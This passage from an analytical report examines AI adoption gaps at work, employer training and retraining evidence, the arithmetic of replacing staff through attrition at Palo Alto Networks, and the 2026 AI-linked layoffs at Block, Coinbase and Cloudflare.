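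The gap by rank is less certain than the others. Chatterji and colleagues found the opposite in logs of business ChatGPT accounts, where early-career workers sent many more messages than their seniors. Leaders may use AI on more days but make fewer requests, or they may overstate their use in surveys.

Women use AI at work somewhat less than men. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports a gap of 4.1 percentage points across 35 European countries, mostly among workers in the occupations that AI could affect most. Differences in education and experience don't explain it. The gap may be temporary, since other researchers found much smaller differences by late 2025. It is wider among older people. In Italy, women aged 18 to 34 were 5 percentage points less likely than men of the same age to have taken up generative AI, and women aged 65 and over were 17.3 points less likely, according to *Generative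 AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025). That survey covered use in general, not only at work. The best predictor of adoption was earlier experience with other language technology, so people who had already taught themselves one such tool were more likely to learn the next.

These gaps reflect more than willingness to learn. A part-time cashier has fewer uses for a chatbot than a lawyer does. Many workers also can't practise at work. In the New York Fed's survey, 37% said their workplace didn't offer AI tools and another 11% said their employer banned them. Some people with access hold back because using AI feels like cheating. Participants in Google's pilots needed reassurance that using AI was legitimate, and Public First recommends that employers give explicit permission.

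The people who are slowest to take up AI may have the most to gain from it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 the same business problem and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. AI improved everyone's performance, and it helped people with less education considerably more, though better-educated people still used the assistant more effectively. But the experiment provided the assistant to people who might never have tried it on their own. Leaving workers to teach themselves therefore probably holds back many of those whom AI would help most.

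Makridis's data show a similar problem. Since 2024, most of the growth in frequent use has come from people who already used AI occasionally, and little from people who had never tried it. By mid-2025, about one in three occasional users was moving up to frequent use between surveys. People who have begun seem to progress quite well by themselves, which supports Arora, but the difficulty is getting the others to begin.

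### What employers can change

Giving people the tools is the cheapest form of help, but it gets them to use AI more readily than it changes how they work. In a trial at 66 firms, researchers randomly gave 7,137 office workers Copilot for six months. About 80% of them used it, and these users spent roughly two fewer hours a week on email in the second half of the trial, according to Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week*. But the researchers found no clear change in how many tasks people did or what kinds of work they took on. The trial ran in 2023 and 2024, before agents were very useful, so people with today's tools may change their work more. Some people with access still don't use the tools regularly. BBVA has given all its employees generative AI tools, and just over half use them every week.

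Managers seem to make a large difference. Makridis found that employees who say their organisation has a clear AI strategy are about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week, after he accounted for their personal characteristics. Part of this gap may exist because employees who use AI a lot have more reason to notice their company's plans for it. He also found that employees tend to see a clear strategy where managers give useful feedback and staff trust the leadership, so a written policy alone may achieve little.

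He also followed people who changed jobs, which is a somewhat better test because it compares the same person at different employers. Frequent AI use was associated with noticeably more burnout among those who saw no clear strategy at work, but hardly any more among those who did. A company that tells its staff to figure out AI on their own may get heavy users who are exhausted.

The effect of paid time is harder to judge. Microsoft let its engineers work slowly for two weeks after their course so that new habits could form, but these were about 70 volunteers or nominees at one of the world's leading AI companies, so their experience is weak evidence about office workers elsewhere. The reasoning for paid time is still sensible. In the New York Fed's survey, 19% of people who used AI at work said tasks took longer because they were still learning. An employee with a full workload has good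 reason to avoid a tool that will slow her down this month, even if it would save her time next year.

Time is scarcer still for people on low pay. In *(404) Job Not Found*, Oduro and Akanegbu (2026) describe disadvantaged American workers who take online AI courses and boot camps hoping to find work. Many find only short-term, badly paid work, and others can't fit the study around their jobs and families. If they are told to learn on their own, they must do so unpaid, on top of these commitments.

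### Retraining after a job loss

A worker who has already lost a job needs a different kind of teaching, usually for another occupation. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act is the main public source of this training in the United States, and it pays for courses ranging from nursing degrees to data analysis with Microsoft Office. Few of these courses teach AI, but they show how well adults from jobs that AI could take over learn new work.

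In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared people who took such courses with similar people who received only help with finding a job. They began with more than 1.6 million periods of training between 2012 and 2023 and had complete records for about 108,000. They matched each trainee with someone who had left the programme in the same year, came from the same broad occupation and had a similar level of AI exposure. They also matched the pairs as closely as possible on age, sex, education and location, then compared their earnings over the nine months afterwards.

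Trainees from the more exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their counterparts, a gain of roughly 14%. Those who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained less, about $1,040. People in exposed occupations don't necessarily use AI, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that learning AI doesn't pay. Cashiers and office clerks, for example, count as highly exposed but may never use a chatbot.

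About 26% to 28% of trainees at least matched their counterparts on both pay and the AI exposure of their new job. In a later version of the paper, which adds data for 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute this mainly to moves into work less exposed to AI, and only partly to courses in skills that complement AI.

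Caseworkers chose the trainees rather than assigning them at random, so they may have picked people who would have done well anyway, although the workers in each pair had similar earnings before training. The gains were largest when employers were short of staff, so they may shrink when jobs are scarce. Karen Ni, one of Hyman's co-authors, warned in the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) that most trainees were displaced workers on low incomes, and that the results don't mean everybody should take a course.

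Results for the same programme as a whole are gloomier. In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) examined 23 million records from 2017 to 2023. They scored each person's change in pay and in how routine their work was from −1 to 1, where 0 means no change. The median score was 0.01. About 27% of participants returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. But only about 5% of participants received any retraining, so these figures mostly describe people who got lighter help. The study also had no comparison group, and its scores exclude people who hadn't found work, which probably makes the programme look better than it was.

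Hyman and colleagues' comparison is therefore better evidence on whether training itself raises pay. Jacobs and Canedy note, however, that older randomised trials of American public programmes found no significant gains in employment or earnings, which is a reason not to rely heavily on one matched study. They found the best results in employer-led programmes, especially apprenticeships, which made up 2% of the training. However, people who get an apprenticeship may have had better prospects to begin with. Results were also worse for older participants.

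Some workers have little to fall back on if retraining fails. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, by Manning and Aguirre, rates 300 occupations on how well their workers could manage a move to another job, using factors such as savings, age, range of skills and nearby jobs. Of the 34.7 million people in the most AI-exposed quarter of the workforce, 23.9 million are in the better-prepared half. Another 3.3 million are both highly exposed and poorly placed to move.

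That last figure depends a lot on the method, since Manning and Aguirre put it at 6.1 million in a January 2026 version. Most people in that earlier group did clerical or administrative work, and 86% were women. An office clerk in her late fifties, with few savings and one large employer in town, is much worse placed to follow Arora's advice than a programmer in San Francisco.

### Why an employer may not pay

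Even if a course works, an employer may refuse to pay for it because a trained employee can take the skill to a rival. The economist Gary Becker analysed this problem in the 1960s. If a skill is just as useful elsewhere, other companies will offer a trained worker more money. The company that paid for her training then has to match the offer or lose her, so it gets only part of the benefit.

An example with invented figures shows how this can stop worthwhile training. Suppose a company spends $2,000 to train an employee, including her wages while she learns. Her work is then worth $200 more a month until new tools make the skill obsolete after two years. To keep her from taking a better offer, the company raises her pay by half of that gain. If she stays for the two years, the company keeps $100 a month, or $2,400 in total, and comes out $400 ahead.

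Now suppose that 2% of trained employees leave each month, Arora's figure for his own company. The chance that an employee is still there after *n* months is 0.98ⁿ, so the company can expect to collect

$100 × (1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98²³) = $100 × (1 − 0.98²⁴) / 0.02 ≈ $1,921.

That is $79 less than the training cost, so a company that cares only about its own return won't provide the training. Yet the training would produce $4,800 of extra work over the two years, some of it at other companies.

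| Assumption | Company collects over two years | After the $2,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves, company keeps half the gain | $2,400 | $400 profit |
| 2% leave each month, company keeps half | $1,921 | $79 loss |
| 1% leave each month, company keeps half | $2,143 | $143 profit |
| 2% leave each month, company keeps all | $3,842 | $1,842 profit |

The speed of change, one of Arora's best arguments against universities, also weakens a company's reason to teach. If the skill lasted only one year, a company that kept half the gain and lost 2% of its staff each month would collect about $1,076.

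This reasoning applies mainly to expensive training, such as Microsoft's three weeks. A half-day course that cost $300 would pay for itself in the fourth month under the same assumptions. The fear of losing staff therefore can't fully explain why so few employers offer any AI training. A lack of interest among workers can't fully explain it either. Hyman and colleagues cite a survey of Danish workers in occupations highly exposed to ChatGPT, in which 43% named the need for more training as the largest barrier to using it. Some companies haven't decided who is responsible for training. Jones describes one, in a field close to law, where human resources, the IT department and team managers kept passing the responsibility to one another.

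Becker expected workers to pay for portable skills themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learned. The New York Fed asked workers without employer-provided AI training how much salary they would give up for an otherwise identical job that offered plenty of it. The average was 11.4%, but 61% would give up nothing. A government can share the cost instead. Britain's Flexible AI Upskilling Fund matched what smaller firms in professional and business services spent on AI training. In the example, a grant for half the cost would turn the $79 loss into a $921 profit. *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026), from Britain's technology department, DSIT, covers how the scheme ran and the firms' starting points, so the effect on their staff isn't known yet.

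Companies do often pay for training, partly because most people are slow to leave. Looking for a job takes effort, and a better offer may mean moving house or losing good colleagues. Training may also persuade people to stay. Workers whose employers offered AI training told the New York Fed that they would want 24.2% more pay, on average, to take an otherwise identical job without it. People's answers about imaginary jobs are a weak guide to what they would do, and Liberty Street Economics notes that these workers may be in jobs where AI is especially useful. But even a modest effect could matter, since in the example a fall in the leaving rate from 2% to 1% a month makes the training profitable.

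The other reason is that a skill may be worth more to the company that teaches it than to anyone else. A rival won't pay extra for it, so the company can keep most of the gain, as in the last row of the table. Babina and colleagues' finding that AI's productivity gains come from firm-specific knowledge suggests that much AI skill is like this. If so, Arora's other argument against universities also supports teaching people at work. If the invoice clerk's skill with AI depends on knowing her company's suppliers, no university can teach it to her, but her employer can, and a competitor would gain much less by hiring her away.

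## Replacing people as they leave

Arora's plan relies mainly on recruitment. He expects that replacing the 2% of staff who leave each month will transform 20% to 25% of his team in a year and give him enough AI-savvy people in three. Palo Alto Networks will still have to do some teaching, because even a recruit who is excellent with AI has to learn how a new employer works.

### The arithmetic of attrition

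The one-year forecast holds if 2% of employees do leave each month. At that rate, a company with 21,000 employees loses 420 people a month and makes 5,040 replacements in a year, equal to 24% of its workforce. Some of those replacements will also leave within the year, so the share of original staff who leave is slightly lower, at 21.5% (1 − 0.98¹²). Both figures fall within Arora's range. After 36 months, 51.7% of the original staff will have left. Neither ITPro nor Burleigh gives a source for the 2% figure other than Arora.

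His three-year forecast is harder to check, because he didn't say how many AI-savvy people would be enough. Suppose that 10% of his staff have the skill at the start, in line with his figure for large companies, and that every replacement has it. The share of staff without the skill then shrinks by 2% each month, so after *n* months the AI-savvy share is

1 − 0.9 × 0.98ⁿ.

That comes to 29% after one year and 57% after three. More than 9,000 of the 21,000 employees would still lack the skill at the end of Arora's three years.

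Even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. AI-savvy employees presumably get more offers from other companies. Replacing one of them with another takes recruiting effort but doesn't raise the AI-savvy share of the workforce, which rises only when somebody without the skill leaves. If those people leave at 1.5% a month instead of 2%, the share reaches about 48% after three years.

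The table gives the AI-savvy share under several assumptions. Each row changes one thing in the first row.

| Assumption | After 12 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leaves at 2% a month, and every replacement is AI-savvy | 29% | 57% |
| Staff without the skill leave at 1.5% a month | 25% | 48% |
| Everyone leaves at 1% a month | 20% | 37% |
| Only four in five replacements are AI-savvy | 25% | 46% |
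| 1% of AI-savvy staff fall behind each month | 27% | 48% |
| The company also grows 6% a year by hiring AI-savvy people | 33% | 63% |
| 1% of staff without the skill learn it each month | 37% | 70% |
| 2% of staff without the skill learn it each month | 45% | 79% |

The table row about falling behind is easy to overlook. Arora's best argument against university courses is that AI changes too fast for them, but it also changes too fast for the people he hires. Someone who wins a hackathon with the agents of 2026 will have to learn to use those of 2028. If 1% of AI-savvy staff failed to keep up each month, the AI-savvy share of staff would never pass two thirds, however long the company kept replacing people.

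The 10% starting point may be too low for a technology company. In Gallup's August survey, 44% of technology employees used AI daily, and a company that started at 44% would reach 73% after three years. But Arora seems to have a much stricter standard in mind than daily use, and he would have far less need for a plan if daily use were enough.

Whatever the starting point, attrition alone leaves many employees who don't use AI well. On the assumptions in the first row of the table, if "enough" meant 80% of staff, about 4,900 more employees would have to learn, leave sooner or lose their jobs by the end of the third year. Learning looks like the most practical option. In the last row, fewer than 400 people a month learn to use AI well, and the company almost reaches 80% without pushing anyone out. Arora's plan therefore needs the training that he says nobody can provide, or at least needs many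 employees to teach themselves successfully.

### Growing, shrinking and buying companies

Hiring for new posts raises the share of AI-savvy staff faster, because the company doesn't have to wait for anyone to leave. Arora seems to expect such hiring in engineering. *Palo Alto Networks CEO Says AI Won’t Reduce His Need for Engineers* (2026) quotes him as saying that every technologist has a list of requested features "longer than their arm", and that companies will first use any capacity AI creates to work through it. If the whole company grew by 6% a year and filled the new posts with AI-savvy people, their share would reach 63% after three years instead of 57%.

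The plan conflicts with Arora's expectation that marketing, human resources and finance will halve within three years. If 2% of his 600 marketing staff left each month and he replaced none of them, 290 would remain after three years. Attrition would shrink the department by almost exactly the amount he predicts, without layoffs, but only if he left the vacancies unfilled instead of giving them to people from hackathons. If people leave regardless of skill, the remaining 290 would be no more AI-savvy than the original 600 unless they learn.

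Acquisitions can raise or lower the share of employees who are AI-savvy. Suppose a company with 17,000 employees has followed the plan for a year, so 29% of them are AI-savvy, and then buys a company with 4,000 employees, of whom 10% are. The combined share falls to 26%, a manageable setback that undoes about two and a half months of progress.

A different purchase could raise the share. *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* (Alspach, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Palo Alto Networks announced a plan to buy Applied Compute for $4.5 billion. The deal would take the company into training secure open-weight AI models (models that others can download and run themselves), and people who do that work are AI-savvy by any definition. *Palo Alto Networks in Talks to Pay $500 Million for AI Security* (Pau) reports that the company was also in talks that month to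 buy Clutch Security, an Israeli start-up, for about $500 million, which would be its fifth acquisition announced in 2026. Few employers that might want to copy Arora's plan can afford to buy whole teams of skilled people.

### Hackathons as a hiring test

Burleigh quotes Arora as saying that he hires "only through" hackathons. ITPro describes them as one source of recruits among others, and AI Magazine says the company uses them to find technical talent. The narrower accounts are more believable. If a typical contest produced ten recruits (an invented but fairly generous number), Palo Alto Networks would need to recruit at almost ten contests every week to replace everyone who leaves. Software contests are also a poor way to find salespeople, and in its annual report for financial year 2025, Palo Alto Networks (2025) said it expected its sales headcount to grow.

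Hackathons suit hiring for technical jobs because they let an employer watch people use AI instead of reading their claims about it, which matters when no diploma certifies the skill. Coding agents can now write most of a small program, so a hackathon is now less a test of typing code than of choosing a problem, giving agents good instructions and noticing when they go wrong. These are close to the skills Arora wants.

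A *work sample* is a hiring test in which applicants do a piece of the job. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined decades of research on hiring tests and put the correlation between work-sample scores and later job performance at about 0.33, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Structured interviews, which put the same planned questions to every applicant, did somewhat better at 0.42. Under standard statistical assumptions, a correlation of 0.33 means that about 61 of every 100 people who score in the top half on the test will also be in the top half at work, compared with 50 if the employer chose at random. The test is useful but leaves plenty of room for mistakes, so "every replacement is AI-savvy" is a very demanding assumption.

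A hackathon is also an imperfect work sample, because it rewards a program that works once, in front of judges. In 许's transcript of the 20VC interview, Arora says that consumers tolerate an AI system's false alarms because a person checks the answer, but a company that lets an agent act by itself can't tolerate any. He guessed that Waymo's driverless cars had needed tens of billions of dollars of training on rare situations. Someone who is good at the slow work of finding and fixing rare failures may not build anything very impressive in a weekend. A team with two days to finish is also likely to skip security, which should worry a security company in particular. And because people usually compete in teams, judges can't easily tell who made the good decisions.

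The format also keeps out people who might do the job well. Parents of small children, people caring for a relative and weekend workers may be unable to attend. Others can't afford the travel, have a disability that makes long sessions difficult or observe a day of rest. Some never hear about the event, because news of it spreads among people who already go to hackathons. An online contest held over two weeks would solve some of these problems, but it would favour people with the most free time unless the organisers limited the hours.

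For sales or finance, an employer could apply the same principle without a contest. It could pay applicants for half a day's work on a realistic task, using the AI tools they would have in the job. A finance applicant might receive a month of invented invoices, some with the wrong total or a duplicate number, and set up a process to check them. The assessor would look at which errors got through and which decisions the applicant left to a person. A sales applicant might use AI to prepare for a meeting with an invented customer, from records that include an outdated claim about the product. An actor playing the customer could then ask about that claim, which an applicant who had only asked a chatbot for a summary would probably repeat.

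Such tests take time to design and mark, so they suit a shortlist better than thousands of applicants. If AI screened the applications first, as Arora proposes, a company could consider many more people than could attend a contest. But a CV contains little reliable evidence of AI skill, and applicants can have AI write it.

### Headcount and job cuts in 2026

Palo Alto Networks grew quickly before the interview, but mostly by buying other companies. Its headcount rose by 5,423, which AI Magazine loosely calls hiring. That figure is net of departures and includes staff who joined through acquisitions. Only 959 of the increase came in the first half of financial year 2026, according to *Palo Alto Networks CEO Says AI Won’t Reduce His Need for Engineers*. The other 4,464 came in the third quarter, which ended on 30 April (Palo Alto Networks, 2026).

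The purchase of CyberArk, an Israeli company whose software controls who can get into a company's systems, explains most of that jump. Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced on 11 February that it had completed the deal. CTech's *Palo Alto’s biggest bet yet pressures forecast, sends shares tumbling* reports that Palo Alto Networks previously employed 16,000 people and was adding about 4,000, the vast majority from CyberArk. Verdict reports that the company completed its purchase of the software firm Chronosphere in January, so even the 959 may include staff who joined through an acquisition rather than by winning a hackathon.

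The net figures leave out a lot of ordinary recruitment. If 2% of 16,000 employees left each month, about 1,900 people left in the first half of the financial year, and the company must have hired nearly 2,900 to end with 959 more employees. But these figures can't show whether the plan is working, because they all predate the interview and a headcount doesn't show how many recruits were AI-savvy.

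They do come from a period when the company was laying people off. On 12 February, the day after the CyberArk deal closed, staff received emails about their future in the merged company, and hundreds learned they would lose their jobs. Estimates of the job cuts rose over the following days. CTech's *Palo Alto Networks lays off hundreds of CyberArk employees* put them at over 10% of CyberArk's staff, and CTech's *Palo Alto to cut over 500 CyberArk jobs after closing $25 billion* at more than 500 people. Globes' *700 CyberArk employees to lose jobs after $25b exit* gave 700, about 18% of CyberArk's workforce. The company refused to give a number and told Globes that the changes affected "a small portion of the combined workforce" in overlapping roles.

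Nothing in these reports connects the cuts to AI skill. Merged companies don't need two payroll departments, and Palo Alto Networks wanted to raise CyberArk's operating margin to 30% within 18 to 24 months, according to CTech. The layoffs show that Arora's company will lay people off for other reasons, but not that he secretly does what Armstrong and Dorsey did. Fortune, ITPro and AI Magazine left this out when they presented the company's gradual approach four months later.

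The pattern of the cuts should also interest his other employees. According to Globes, CyberArk staff said that the internal IT department lost about half its people and that there were substantial cuts in finance, human resources, marketing and sales, but none in research and development. Arora later predicted that finance, human resources and marketing would shrink by half, but he expects to keep needing engineers.

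Attrition could have removed as many people as the layoffs did. If 2% of CyberArk's 4,000 employees had left each month and nobody had replaced them, 700 would have gone in between nine and ten months, which is within the notice period some laid-off staff received. But the company would not have chosen which 700 people left. It might have lost engineers it wanted and kept two payroll departments. Arora's plan for AI skill has the same weakness, because the company doesn't choose where vacancies occur.

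### Who bears the cost

Attrition is gentler than a layoff for an employee who wants to stay, because it lets people leave when they choose, usually with another job arranged. The CyberArk staff received three to 12 months' notice. Many had to keep working and hand over their knowledge to Palo Alto Networks' teams, which some described to Globes as training their own replacements. Some managers didn't know in advance which of their people would go.

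However, Globes reports that the laid-off staff got severance packages of four to five months' salary, and that those who stayed until their final day also got a bonus. People who resign normally get neither, so an employee who would have left within the year anyway might prefer to be laid off. Attrition appeals to employers partly because it costs them much less.

Attrition is gentle only if people leave for their own reasons. A company can increase attrition by making work unpleasant for people it wants to lose, and their departures will still count as voluntary. There is no report that Palo Alto Networks does this, but Arora does use pressure. In the published quotations, the "Darwinian competition" that 20VC advertised takes place among his 14 senior leaders, not between teams with prizes for winners and penalties for losers. He told 20VC that leaders must be ambitious, competitive and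 willing to learn, and must "want to win".

Arora's manner probably adds to the pressure. Garfinkle (2026), in *Why Sam Altman takes his hardest questions to Nikesh Arora*, writes that Arora had a reputation at Google for reducing people to tears, which he does not dispute. He told her that anyone who comes to a meeting unprepared will know it by the end. A senior executive with plenty of savings and other offers may find this bracing. But Arora wants the 14 to motivate the people below them in turn. A payroll clerk whose manager asks every three days what she has done with AI may reasonably hear a threat, and if she resigns because of it, she is counted in the 2%.

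The harm to applicants is harder to see. A strict version of the plan would close about 5,000 vacancies a year to anyone who couldn't already use AI well. Some of the people shut out work for employers that provide no AI tools or forbid them, so they have had little chance to practise. They get no notice or severance, and they don't appear in any count of layoffs. The company offers as many jobs as before, but it shifts the work of learning AI from its own staff, whom it could teach, to outsiders, who must learn at their own expense before they apply.

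This could also slow the plan down. Less skilled employees can move elsewhere if only one company hires this way, but if most large companies do, they will find it risky to resign, and the people Arora needs to leave will stay. If 1% of employees left each month instead of 2%, 37% of his staff would be AI-savvy after three years, not 57%. Jobs outside engineering were already scarce in early 2026. One of the laid-off CyberArk employees, who worked in human resources, told Globes that she didn't expect to find another job within a year. Under a policy of pure attrition, she would have kept her job and had good reason to stay in it.

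## Cutting staff over AI

Arora's best evidence that firms replace workers who don't learn AI is the deep staff cuts by Brian Armstrong at Coinbase and Jack Dorsey at Block. Burleigh quotes Arora as saying they set out to "decimate" their organisations because they saw "no redemption" for their staff. But Armstrong cut far fewer people than Arora said, and both men mostly gave other reasons for the cuts.

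Burleigh adds a third company, Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from attack. All three announced their layoffs within ten weeks of each other in early 2026.

### The layoffs at Block, Coinbase and Cloudflare

Block announced the largest cut, from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Dorsey's reason, in the company's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, was that a much smaller team using AI tools "can do more and do it better". In an email to staff, which Markets Media's *Coinbase Reduces Staff by 14%* (2026) reprints, Armstrong first cited a weak cryptocurrency market, which meant Coinbase had to lower its costs, and then AI. Prince and Zatlyn told Cloudflare's employees in *Building for the future* that the company was redesigning every team and role for a time when AI agents do much of the work.

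| Company | Announced | Jobs cut | Share of staff | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 26 February 2026 | Over 4,000 | Over 40% | Smaller teams can do more with AI |
| Coinbase | 5 May 2026 | Just under 700 | About 14% | Weak crypto market, then AI |
| Cloudflare | 7 May 2026 | Over 1,100 | About 20% | Redesigning work around AI agents |

*Coinbase didn't just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) is the source for the Coinbase headcount, and *'Today is a hard day'* (Business Today, 2026) is the source for Cloudflare's date and percentage.

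Arora's figure of 30% to 40% is slightly low for Block and more than double the actual figure for Coinbase. Together, the two companies cut roughly 4,700 of 15,000 jobs, or 31%, but he probably wasn't combining them.

### How the companies chose

Dorsey says Block planned its cuts by estimating how many people it needed, whereas "no redemption" implies that executives let employees go because they decided those employees couldn't learn. He describes the process in Sequoia Capital's *Jack Dorsey*, an interview he gave alongside Roelof Botha, a Sequoia partner who sits on Block's board. After the 2025 holidays, when many of his colleagues tried the latest AI tools, he asked his team whether they would build Block the same way if they were starting now. They all said no. They then estimated the fewest people who could keep the service running, how many more they needed to satisfy regulators,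 and how many more to grow and rebuild the company around AI. With a small buffer for mistakes, the total was roughly 6,000.

This method begins with the work Block needs done. Employees whose posts aren't needed for that work lose their jobs, however quickly they might have learned to use AI. Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer, gave a similar account to Estrada (2026) in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*. She said that Block had no percentage target and that leaders across the company built their plans from the ground up. She also promised to invest in reskilling the employees who stayed, which suggests that Block thought its people could be trained.

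Individual ability probably still mattered. If a team of ten engineers had to shrink to six, someone had to choose who stayed, and Dorsey recalls asking every day whether Block was keeping "the right set of folks". Armstrong's email comes closer to Arora's description. He wrote that Coinbase would concentrate around "AI-native talent who can manage fleets of agents" and would try one-person teams. But he also wanted no more than five layers of staff below the top two executives, with some leaders supervising 15 people or more and every manager also doing the team's work. Under that design, some managers would lose their posts even if they were excellent with AI.

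Cloudflare's account contradicts Arora's most directly. Prince and Zatlyn wrote that the cuts were not "an assessment of individuals' performance". According to *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce* (Angelo, 2026), Prince later explained in the Wall Street Journal that the vast majority of those who left were "measurers", meaning people in middle management, finance, legal, internal auditing and revenue recognition. Cloudflare's use of AI had risen by more than 600% in three months, and the founders' email lists finance among the departments running thousands of agent sessions a day. Cloudflare therefore cut finance jobs even though, by its own account, its finance staff were already using agents.

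Public statements don't fully reveal motives. A chief executive who thought his employees were unteachable would be unwise to write it down, since it would insult the people leaving and might help them sue. Arora may also have heard a franker version in private. Still, Dorsey and Prince gave specific accounts of how they chose, and both describe cutting positions. Neither has publicly said anything that supports the claim that they tried to train people and gave up.

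Arora was more accurate about bringing in new people. Ahuja expected Block to keep hiring in sales and AI-focused engineering, and Prince said Cloudflare had a record number of open positions. Both companies chose to recruit for some jobs while laying off people they might have retrained to fill them. A lawyer can't become an AI engineer in a few weeks, but some of the finance staff could perhaps have moved into sales.

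### Companies where this might not work

The published quotations don't include Arora's reasons for thinking that Armstrong's approach "Doesn't Work Everywhere", as 20VC put it, but his remark that companies can't tolerate an agent's false alarms suggests one. His customers rely on Palo Alto Networks to stop intruders. If a security company cut too many people, it might not discover the mistake until somebody broke into a customer's systems.

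The three companies also had circumstances that many others lack. Coinbase earns much of its money from trading, so its income falls when the crypto market is quiet, which gave it a reason to cut costs quickly with or without AI. Block works remotely, so almost everything its employees do leaves a message, a document or a recording. Dorsey wants an AI system to read these and tell people what is happening across the company, which used to be a large part of a manager's job. Hospitals and building firms have far less of their work in a form that AI can search.

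Brian Halligan, who interviewed Dorsey for Sequoia, asked whether the model would suit companies with poorer data. Dorsey thought it probably would for businesses that keep deepening their understanding of people, but was much less hopeful about other companies. Botha added that they "don't have it all figured out". These remarks are more cautious than Dorsey's letter, which predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year.

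### Dismissals over AI use

A company can also dismiss individuals because they won't use AI or can't learn to use it well. Coinbase did this in 2025, long before its layoffs. Armstrong bought licences for two AI coding assistants and told every engineer to set them up within the week. He then held a Saturday meeting for those who hadn't. That August he told John Collison on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* that some of them had a good reason, such as having just returned from a trip, and that he fired the rest.

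Armstrong had asked very little of the engineers. He told them they didn't have to use the tools every day until the company had done some training, and the people he fired had ignored an instruction that would have taken perhaps half an hour to follow. The episode shows how Coinbase treats employees who refuse to try AI, but not how it treats those who try it and remain bad at it.

Accenture, the consulting company, is a better example of that. In September 2025 its chief executive, Julie Sweet, told investors that Accenture was "exiting" people for whom, in its experience, reskilling was not a viable path to the skills it needed. This is much closer to "no redemption" than anything in Dorsey's letter or Armstrong's email. But Accenture had taught the basics of generative AI to more than 550,000 employees before concluding that some people wouldn't benefit from training. Sweet didn't explain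 how the company identified them, and a consultant whose speciality is no longer in demand may count as impossible to reskill even if she uses AI well.

The software company IgniteTech fits Arora's description best. Fortune reported in August 2025 that its chief executive, Eric Vaughan, had replaced nearly 80% of the staff in about a year, starting in 2023. He had ordered everyone to work only on AI every Monday and had paid for training, but many employees resisted. Vaughan did what Arora attributes to Armstrong and Dorsey, but at a much smaller company and mainly because employees were unwilling to adopt AI. AI tools were far worse in 2023 than they are today, so some of the sceptics' doubts may have been justified.

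Outsiders can find it hard to tell layoffs from dismissals. Three weeks before Block's big cut, *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that the company was telling hundreds of people that they might lose their jobs during annual performance reviews. Because Block wanted fewer posts as well as reviewing individual performance, someone who left that way may never learn whether a better review would have saved their job.

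The difference matters to a worker deciding how to respond to Arora's warning. The Coinbase engineers could have kept their jobs by installing software. If Cloudflare had decided that AI should do its internal auditing, an auditor there probably couldn't have saved her job by learning anything. Cloudflare's severance was generous, though, with full base pay until the end of 2026, nearly eight months. Block paid 20 weeks' salary plus a week for each year of service, and Coinbase paid its laid-off American staff at least 16 weeks plus two for each year. People who lose their jobs for refusing an instruction often get no severance.

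### What happened afterwards

Block rehired about four of the laid-off workers within weeks, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026), including one who said the company had blamed his layoff on a clerical error. Particle.news' *Block Rehires At Least Four Workers After 4,000 Layoffs* describes a recruiter who returned after his manager appealed to senior leaders, and a technical lead, Richard Hesse, who said that critical work was understaffed. Block's leaders agreed to take back some of Hesse's teammates, but not enough to restore the team to its earlier size.

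Four people out of more than 4,000 is a tiny share, and any layoff decided in a hurry will include some errors. Dorsey told Sequoia that Block considered and carried out the cut in under three weeks, and admitted mistakes. The number of people rehired is also a poor measure of those mistakes. Some people Block needed will have found other jobs or refused to come back, and managers may have covered the gaps by dropping work.

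Block's finances have improved since then. In the third quarter of 2026, its gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) rose 22% from a year earlier to $3.23 billion, and its adjusted operating income rose 92% to $923 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026). Shaju and Srivastava (2026) report in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* that the company now expects $12.63 billion in gross profit for 2026, up from the $12.20 billion it expected in February.

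It is tempting to credit the layoffs, but gross profit was already growing by 24% in the last quarter before them. 24/7 Wall St. attributes the jump in operating income almost entirely to Cash App, Block's payment app, which is lending much more money to its users. The published figures allow a rough check:

- Gross profit was about $570 million higher than a year earlier.
- Losses on loans and other customer debts were about $240 million higher, which leaves $330 million.
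- Adjusted operating income rose by $443 million, so Block's other costs must have fallen by about $110 million.

On this estimate, lower costs account for roughly a quarter of the improvement. Wages are presumably a large part of that, and the saving on wages alone may be bigger than the overall saving, since spending on other things, such as AI, could have risen. Product development, which includes the pay of many of the engineers, cost $636 million in the quarter, 11% less than a year before, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The same report puts the cost of the restructuring at about $495 million, or roughly $120,000 for each person who left. At $110 million a quarter, Block would need a little over a year to earn that back.

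商傳媒 concludes that AI and automation are making up for the missing staff. That may well be true, and Block has continued to release products, including a voice model in October. But a lending business can keep growing for some time on software that departed engineers wrote. If Block kept too few people to maintain it, a year or two might pass before repairs slowed noticeably or planned features failed to appear. Losses on customers' debts also rose 66%, about three times as fast as gross profit, though staff numbers may have nothing to do with that.

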